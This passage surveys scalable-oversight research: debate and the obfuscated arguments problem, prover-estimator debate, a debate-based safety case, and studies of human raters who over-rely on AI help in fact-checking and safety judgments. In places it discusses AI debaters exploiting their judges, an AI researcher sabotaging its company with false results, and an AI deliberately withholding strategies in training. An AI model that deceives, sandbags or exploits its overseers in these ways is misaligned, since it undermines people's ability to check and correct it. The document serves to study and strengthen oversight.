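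According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate succeeds only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Panels of AI judges had trouble with shared mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outvoted copy gave in 26% of the time when it was right and only 18% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were wrong. With seven judges, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58% to 64%, but it didn't help panels of copies.

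Training debaters against AI judges has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which this training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with ordinary training on AI feedback. Neither result shows what debaters would learn from training against human judges.

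### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater who has read a short story can usually find the sentence that exposes a lie. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when the honest debater can't, in a 2020 post titled *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. It grew out of debates on physics questions, with people in all the roles. The problem arises as follows:

1. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false answer. It has, say, 100 steps, each of which looks plausible.
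2. The honest debater knows that the answer is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but can't tell which. The dishonest debater may not know either.
3. The judge can't check 100 steps, so the honest debater has to pick one to dispute. If only one is wrong, a guess has a 1% chance of finding it.
4. The judge checks the disputed step, finds nothing wrong, and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge could instead accept the objection that there is a mistake somewhere in the argument. But then a dishonest debater could use the same objection against any long, correct argument. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a long, plausible argument and an opponent who can't find a flaw in it.

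For example, quick tests can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose the honest debater has run one, but the judge can't follow how it works. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into a million intervals, and says of each interval that it contains no factor. At least one of these million claims is false, but to find it, the honest debater might have to factor the number, which could take far longer than anyone has. In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, the opponent won, but only because it could do the counting.

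Telling a lie can therefore take much less work than refuting it, which is the reverse of what Irving and colleagues hoped. The experiments with stories can't show how often this would happen, because a text of a few thousand words is unlikely to contain a flaw that nobody can find.

### Making the prover find the flaw

The 2018 theory let the honest debater use unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with limited computing power, even against a more powerful opponent. These debates work if the honest side can carry out all the reasoning itself, since it can then see which step its opponent changed. The result doesn't cover an honest debater who knows the conclusion is false but can't work through the argument.

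In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate for that case. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to say which one is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and says its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge.

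With the 100-step argument, the estimator can say that each step is 99% likely to be right, which is an honest answer if it thinks one step is wrong but doesn't know which. To win, the prover would have to point to a step where 99% is a bad estimate, and it can't do that if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The prover now has to search for the flaw, which the honest debater had to do before and couldn't.

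The mathematical guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps isn't stable, because raising each step's chance of being right from 99% to 99.9% raises the whole chain's chance from 37% to 90%. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence. It's unclear whether every important truth has such an argument.

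Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving considered what else debate would need in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is about an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the AI good at the debate game.
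2. An AI that is good at the debate game is mostly honest.
3. The AI won't become much less honest while the company uses it.
4. The company can tolerate some dishonest answers.

The first claim could fail if the AI deliberately avoids trying certain strategies in training, so that training can't reward them. The third depends on training continuing while the AI is in use. The fourth excludes many uses. A research program can survive a few false results among thousands, but debate alone wouldn't be enough for a decision in which one lie could cause a disaster.

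The second claim depends on the human judges as well as on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments. Khan's judges were wrong in about one debate in eight. Random mistakes wouldn't matter much, but if the judges were usually wrong about one kind of claim, such as those that flatter their views, training would reward lying about such claims. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that makes a similar point about debates and suggests varied juries as a partial remedy.

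## Checking facts with AI help

Carro's judges had agreed not to look anything up, but raters who check facts can normally search the web, and so can an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how best to combine human raters and AI at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the project, Bridgers (2024) said the team chose fact-checking because it is already hard for people, yet its answers are more objective than judgments of quality or taste.

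Each rater saw a whole answer and judged one sentence of it. In the paper's example, the answer is about why some lakes are green, and the sentence is about phosphorus and nitrogen acting as fertilizers for algae. The raters were paid online workers with no special skill in fact-checking. Three trained fact-checkers also judged every sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

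1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations as evidence.
4. It explains what the evidence shows about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded the third or so of runs that were badly formatted, and took the most common verdict from the rest. The checker's confidence was the share of these remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 18 of 30 runs gave the verdict "accurate" and 12 gave "inaccurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6. Verdicts with higher confidence were right more often, and the next step depends on this.

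### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters working without AI were correct on 75.1%, and a majority vote among them was correct on 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). A developer who had to use one source of judgments for every sentence would therefore choose the AI.

Hybridization means collecting human and AI judgments separately and choosing between them item by item. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right about 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. On the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92.4% of the time, so the combined accuracy was

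(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%

The gain over the AI alone is statistically significant but small, at about 30 more sentences judged correctly. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%, because they never saw some 125 mistakes that the AI was confident about. Missing these mistakes is a serious weakness if the labels are for training.

Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave about the highest accuracy on these same sentences, which makes the result look better than it should. Many other thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI's, so the gain probably isn't an accident. For a fair test, though, they would need to choose the threshold on one set of sentences and measure accuracy on another.

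Hybridization can also use agreement between a person and an AI instead of confidence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their verdict is accepted if they agree, and a second person is asked if they don't. The simulation used existing data from ten sets of judgments, including medical images, deepfakes and news headlines. On all ten, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

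The rule did well because people often reject correct advice that contradicts them. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen the advice agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the rule was still more accurate on average. The rule also needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, so part of its advantage came from extra human work.

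### Evidence without a verdict

After hybridization, raters get the sentences that the checker is worst at. It isn't clear that they should see the checker's work. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

Jain and colleagues therefore ran ten experiments in parallel, each with a different group of about 72 people. One group worked without AI, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. One of these groups saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, much like a single-round debate. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the forms of AI help with the clearest results.

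| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

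The last two columns show two ways of misusing an assistant. Over-reliance means raters do worse with help than without it when the AI is wrong. Under-reliance means they still give the wrong verdict when the AI is right. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts had the least under-reliance and the most over-reliance, and the two nearly canceled out. Adding the confidence score didn't fix this. Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw only the overall verdict and its confidence score.

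Evidence was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. This is probably because the AI can find the right web page and then misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly, but may adopt the AI's misreading if shown that too. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw in how the experiment measures over-reliance. It counts the AI as "wrong" whenever its final verdict is wrong, even if all the evidence it showed was good.

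Verdicts might do better on easier sentences, where the AI is right more often. Suppose the accuracies in the table stay fixed and the AI is right a share a of the time. Then the expected accuracies, in percent, are:

- With evidence: 79.3a + 64(1 − a)
- With evidence, reasoning and verdicts: 86a + 45(1 − a)
- AI alone: 100a

Showing raters evidence works better than showing them the AI's verdicts until a reaches about 0.74. Once a passes about 0.76, the AI alone does better than raters who see its verdicts. Showing individual raters the verdict is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those values. Where raters would gain the most from following the AI, a developer can use the AI without them.

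The case for evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Its advantage over no help has a p-value of 0.023, which is not corrected for the researchers having tried nine forms of help. If none of the nine worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one having a p-value this low. Evidence was significantly better than only two of the other forms, the two-sided arguments and the verdict with confidence.

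The two-sided arguments weren't a good test of debate either. The checker hadn't been trained to argue for a chosen side, and neither argument answered the other. Raters also had twice as much text to read as with any other form, and they may have ignored it.

### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

An earlier experiment found much the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 online workers 20 claims each that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some workers saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others saw ChatGPT's explanation, based on the same paragraphs, of whether the claim was true.

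The two groups were about equally accurate (73% and 74%, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim). Splitting the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right answer shows how different they were:

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
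| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

People shown a wrong explanation did much worse than chance. Many said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation didn't support the conclusion. Those who caught a wrong explanation mostly did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

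Seeing explanations for both answers protected people from this, but made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when it argued against the claim, but when it argued for the claim, it said that Wikipedia ranked him third, and some participants believed it.

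Each group had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is now out of date. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar effect with 162 people and a newer model. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. For example, one was that a study had used drones with thermal cameras, when it had used motion-activated cameras on the ground. Participants checked the details against the full article, three retrieved paragraphs or an AI explanation.

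Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly (86%, 83% and 81%), but people shown the explanation accepted far more of the answers. The reported averages imply false positive rates of about 26% with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The loss of accuracy was mainly on lists and summaries, and explanations did no measurable harm on short answers such as a location.

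The 60% is probably higher than it would be in practice. The researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that the AI would assess whether each answer was correct. This makes the explanations similar to consultancy.

Explanations may mislead people less when the evidence is easy to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, with two source documents one click away. People accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. None of these differences was statistically significant.

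Si's participants who got both the explanation and the paragraphs were still right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong, but they had ten paragraphs to read instead of two documents. Warren's participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of giving a verdict, which made it easy to avoid judging doubtful cases. Even so, explanations made them read less. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one.

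### Time spent per rating

Si's participants took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. Irons's participants took 25 seconds with an explanation, 33 with retrieved paragraphs and 46 with the full article. Explanations save time mainly because people read less, but reading less also makes them miss more errors.

In Jain's experiments, AI help made raters slower. Within the ten parallel experiments, where everyone rated the same kinds of sentences, every form of help increased the time per rating, and search results alone increased it the most. Jain's raters could already search the web, so the AI's material probably added to their research instead of replacing it. Raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first round, 14.2 in the parallel experiments and 13.0 in a later round, but these speeds aren't directly comparable. The first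 round covered all 1,918 sentences without help, the parallel experiments covered only the 611 that the checker was less sure about, and the later round covered the full set again, mostly with help.

Hybridization saves far more time than this takes, because people rate only 15% of the sentences. In a rerun of the evidence experiment, raters completed 14.8 ratings an hour and each sentence got about six ratings. At that rate, the 280 sentences still take about 120 hours to rate. Hybridization with these ratings got about 70 more labels right than the AI alone.

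### What changed when raters had practice

Jain and colleagues opened that rerun of the evidence experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so that each sentence would get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these votes raised the accuracy of hybridization to 91.3%, the paper's best result, from 89.3% with the unassisted raters of the first round.

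The raters in the rerun had evidence, but many also had more practice. In a third wave of experiments, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and hybridization with their majority votes reached 90.3%. Practice alone could therefore explain about half of the two-point gain, though the number of ratings per sentence also differed between rounds.

With practiced raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Hybridization reached 90.5% accuracy with evidence and 90.3% without it. Showing raters the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

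Practice helps explain this. Someone who has learned to search well will often find the same pages as the checker, and a verdict that is right 60.5% of the time is less useful to someone who is right 74% of the time alone than to someone who is right 67% of the time. But practice may not be the whole explanation, because raters chose whether to come back and the weaker ones may have dropped out.

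Practice with an AI doesn't always build skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing their judgments with an AI. They did better during the discussions, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Jain's raters had all been told to do their own research, which may be why they improved, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

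Paying for accuracy had a smaller effect than practice. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unassisted raters offered the bonus did better on sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% versus 61.4% without the bonus), but not significantly better overall. Raters still over-relied on the AI's verdicts when offered the bonus, so carelessness probably wasn't the main cause.

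These results all come from one task, in which each label covers a single sentence. They don't show whether raters would notice that an answer leaves out something important, or that its sentences are each true but misleading together. The paper also reports accuracy but not the false positive rate, so it's unclear how many of the corrected labels were for false sentences the AI had accepted. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, have since studied the question beyond fact-checking.

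### Would experts need different help?

Jain and colleagues take the later round as a warning that help designed for ordinary raters may not suit more skilled ones. Their practiced raters had become better at checking facts in general, but they weren't experts. An expert in medicine or law also knows things that are hard to find with a web search.

Other evidence is more encouraging about skilled raters, though it compares people by education rather than by skill at checking facts. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, help from GPT-4o made people at every level of education more accurate. On claims from after GPT-4o's training data ended, people with its help scored 74–83%, depending on their education, while GPT-4o alone scored 71%.

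In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists on much harder material. PhD-level researchers checked claims in long AI-written reports that answered questions from their own fields. The study hid some claims with known answers among the others, and most of these hidden claims contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

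An AI agent then checked the same claims. When it disagreed with a specialist, it presented its verdict, reasons and evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the label. The first round raised accuracy to about 80%, and two more rounds with stronger agents raised it to 90.9%. In the first round, the specialists corrected about four in five of their mistakes when the AI was right, and changed a correct label about one time in six when the AI was wrong.

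These specialists saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, the kind of help that harmed Jain's practiced raters. Unlike Jain's raters, they had already recorded their own answers, so the AI's verdict couldn't shape their first look at the claim. The agent was also right on about 73% of the known-answer claims, compared with 60.8% for the specialists, while Jain's checker was less accurate than the practiced raters on the sentences both had judged. Whether AI help improves judgments may depend less on the raters' general skill than on whether they are more accurate than the AI on the items in front of them.

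The specialists' improvement isn't all due to the AI's arguments, because they also got up to three more chances to examine the same claims, and no comparison group rechecked its work without AI. Specialists reexamined a claim only when they disagreed with the AI, so mistakes they shared with the AI went uncorrected. In the first round, these shared mistakes made up 11.2% of the answers on known-answer claims.

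## Tests of AI assistance across many tasks in 2026

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

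The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews and for identifying birds in photographs:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
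| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. A rater judging work they couldn't have done is probably closer to the hotel review case than to the bird case. Rating is also a decision task, the type on which the human-AI combination did worst (g = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, g was 0.19, but there were too few of these to be sure the true figure is above zero.

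This comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because choosing the better of two scores after the fact favors the one raised by luck. However, newer experiments show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the AI would have done better without the person.

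### Two likely answers or a list of subtasks

Rishub Jain, who led the Gemini fact-checking study, also led two broader tests in 2026. Xu and colleagues published the first in May, using 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included web-search questions, long stories, graduate-level science, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The assisting AI was GPT-5-mini, and the raters were 420 online workers with no special expertise.

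The researchers left out one source because the AI got 98% of its items right, and used 40% of the remaining items to set the rules for combining judgments. On the other 952 items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of three raters was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between them by confidence gave 69.3%, about four more right answers than the AI alone. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting so small a gain. The possible gain was also limited, because the raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items.

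Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on items where the AI was least confident. The first showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy on the 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from the 46 items that the AI had answered correctly, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Weighted by number of items, the gain on the first group accounts for about 6.6 of the 9.9 points. Raters adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

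AI help also made majority voting less useful. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% without AI help, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% with it. We would expect this if the AI's suggestions led raters to make the same mistakes.

For the second kind of help, the AI split each item into about nine subtasks and answered those it was confident about. The rater answered the rest, and the AI combined these answers into a final one. The table shows how many items each approach got right, with human answers decided by majority vote.

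| Items | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-search questions | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Very hard expert questions | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 13 of 46 | 12 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Detecting deception | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

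Subtasks worked well for web-search questions that chain several facts together, because a person can look up each fact separately. Scores on stories also improved, but only to the AI's own score, and the AI answered more than 99% of those subtasks itself. In science, the AI sometimes gave confident but wrong answers to every subtask, and the final step did not catch the mistakes.

Xu and colleagues report a gain of zero points on deception in their introduction, but their detailed results show an accuracy of zero. The AI had split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. For example, it turned a conversation about gardening into ten subtasks on matters such as weeds and ground cover. None of the subtasks was to check whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the raters had no chance to point it out.

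The groups in this table are small. Even the unassisted raters could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

### A loss that the total hides

The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), by Shi, Christ and colleagues, was larger and focused on judgments that matter for AI safety. Its 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, and whether an AI had been deceptive. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments, three per item in each of three conditions: no help, likely answers, and subtasks.

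Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help from the May study. Raters now saw up to three likely answers, in random order and without the AI's confidence, to discourage them from simply following its top answer. In the subtask condition, the AI explained how each subtask related to the question, to keep the subtasks relevant. Raters could edit the answers the AI had filled in, and they reviewed the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the likely answers and Gemini 3 Flash the subtasks.

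Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the results look very different once the items are separated by whether the same AI model had answered them correctly on its own:

| What raters had | All items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 76.2% | 36.7% |
| Likely answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 83.5% | 20.6% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
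| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

(The figures for "AI right" are calculated from the paper's other results.)

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, so the totals in the first two rows are

No help: 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%

Likely answers: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 61.7%

Out of 1,000 items, raters with help got about 48 more right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer right where it was wrong. The total fell by only 8, but the raters' ability to correct Sonnet fell by 44%. A developer who already has Sonnet's answers gains nothing from the 48, because Sonnet got those right.

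With subtasks, raters' overall accuracy rose by two points, but their accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell by 14 points. Measuring only overall accuracy would have made the subtasks look successful.

On the household tasks, raters without help wrongly accepted 10.3% of detailed unsafe plans. They accepted 18.8% after seeing likely answers and 15.1% with subtasks. Both kinds of help also led them to accept more safe plans, so the help made them more lenient, which could affect training.

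Offering several answers did little to make raters consider the alternatives. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 16% of the time for chatbot replies and 11% of the time on a deception dataset. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so Sonnet probably explained that answer more convincingly than the others.

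Subtasks could steer raters too. In one case, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art of television writing. One reply discussed the point and asked a question back, while the other opened by calling the concern "completely valid and shared by many". The user and all three unassisted raters preferred the first. The three raters with subtasks saw answers already filled in, with the second reply marked as more empathetic and better overall, and all three chose it.

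In another case, raters had to identify a Danish film director from the gaps between three people's birth years. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the help showed raters only its three subtasks. Each subtask started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

### How much the comparison can bear

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random. The raters in one condition may have been better than those in another, so small differences such as 62.5% versus 61.7% mean little. The opposite changes in the last two columns are harder to explain by differences in rater skill, because weaker raters would probably do worse on both kinds of items.

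The AI assistants also couldn't search the web. The standalone models could on two datasets, so the assistants may have given raters worse answers than the standalone models produced. Giving raters likely answers lowered accuracy on web-search questions by 26 points, the largest loss, and the assistants' lack of web search probably contributed. On a dataset about when laws and medical guidance should treat groups differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

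Each kind of help used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. It also had no expert raters, who might have recognized more of the AI's mistakes.

On one dataset, most of the apparent benefit of subtasks came from a formatting problem that Shi and colleagues later noticed and fixed. The software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people typed "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE". It discarded almost none of the ratings made with subtasks because their interface controlled the format.

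### Choosing between the rater and the AI

Without help, raters and Sonnet were about equally accurate but often wrong on different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If someone could always pick the correct answer when either the rater or Sonnet had it, accuracy would be 78.0% (49.8% + 12.7% + 15.5%), which is 12.7 points above Sonnet alone. With raters who had seen Sonnet's likely answers, the maximum would be only about 72%, because those raters corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

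The choice matters only for the 28.2% of items where exactly one party is right. Always choosing Sonnet gets 55% of these right. A rule that got 60% right would score 49.8% + 0.6 × 28.2%, or 66.7%, only 1.4 points better than Sonnet alone. A rule would have to choose correctly on nearly all of these items to get near the ceiling.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two parties alone. Some rules helped a little. The best one for Sonnet and unassisted raters raised accuracy across all 3,163 test items from 67.0% to 68.0%, with a ceiling of 79.1%.

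Confidence is a poor guide partly because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet had stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini 68%. Chance would give 50%, and Xu and colleagues found about that for GPT-5-mini on their deception items.

Adjusting the AI's confidence figures to match its track record doesn't solve this. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

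The AI's most confident mistakes are the worst problem. On unsafe household tasks, people were right in 39 cases where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked. A rule that sends cases to people only when the AI seems unsure would leave these with Sonnet. One rule for Gemini sent only 54 of the 3,163 items to people and recovered 15 of the 418 available corrections.

A model's low confidence doesn't reliably mean that a person would do better, because some problems are hard for people too. When Sonnet's five answers to cultural knowledge questions were split, people were right in 33 of the disagreements and Sonnet was right in 17. When its answers to reasoning puzzles were split, people were right in 11 and Sonnet was right in 17.

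Rules based on the content of a question haven't worked better so far. In the May study, people were good at spotting social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Shi and colleagues wrote these and similar patterns into instructions for an AI that decided who should answer each item. On average, this approach did about a point worse than always using the AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

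The 78.0% ceiling also overstates what better rules could achieve, because it counts raters' lucky guesses. If every item were a yes-or-no question, a rule that picked the right answer whenever either Sonnet or a coin flip was right would score 65.3% plus half of the remaining 34.7%, or about 83%. Many items had more than two possible answers, so random guessing would add less on the real set, but some of the raters' corrections were surely luck.

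On clearly specified household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they were still right in most of the disagreements. Pairing Sonnet with people gave a higher ceiling than pairing it with Gemini (79.1% versus 74.9% on the test items), because the two AI models shared more mistakes.

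### Asking for a judgment before giving advice

Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict, which worked best in the Gemini fact-checking study, or asking for their judgment before showing any advice. They tested neither approach. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a standard design for the second, in which a person gives an answer and a confidence rating, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer and confidence rating.

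One advantage is that the first answer stays on record, so if a rater abandons a correct answer because of the AI's advice, a developer can still use the original in a vote or compare it with the AI's. The rater also has to think about the item before reading the AI's explanation. But raters may then favor their own first answer because of confirmation bias, and those who stick to it will also reject good advice.

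A small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people are more likely to keep their first answer when they are confident in it. In 206 cases where 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% of the time when most confident. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but it would also make confident mistakes less likely to be corrected.

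Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may also preserve their doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy partly restored their willingness to decline. If raters confidently copy the AI's answer instead of saying "I don't know", the developer loses a useful signal to look elsewhere for an answer.

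Shi and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they combined judgments. Raters with subtasks reported more confidence, so the rule for combining judgments selected their answers more often. The combined result was half a point worse than with unassisted raters, though the difference could be due to chance.

Medicine offers a more hopeful example of keeping human and AI judgments separate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from medical professionals and AI models was more accurate than using either alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. The human participants had medical training, so the result may not apply to raters who know little about the subject.

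### Experts and planted mistakes

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tried the judgment-first design with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points, and 26 of these errors could be analysed.

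The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were off by the maximum of four points. Their instructions were to "verify, don't copy", so raters who weren't expecting mistakes might catch fewer.

They rarely changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of ratings when the AI's score was planted and 17% when it was correct. Only 17% of the changes on planted items moved toward the planted score. Committing to an answer first may therefore have protected them from bad advice, but may also have limited what they gained from good advice. The study can't separate this from other causes, because everyone followed the same procedure.

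On items without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. Part of this improvement could come from scoring the same videos twice. A researcher who had seen the AI's comments also set the reference scores. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references that didn't use the AI.

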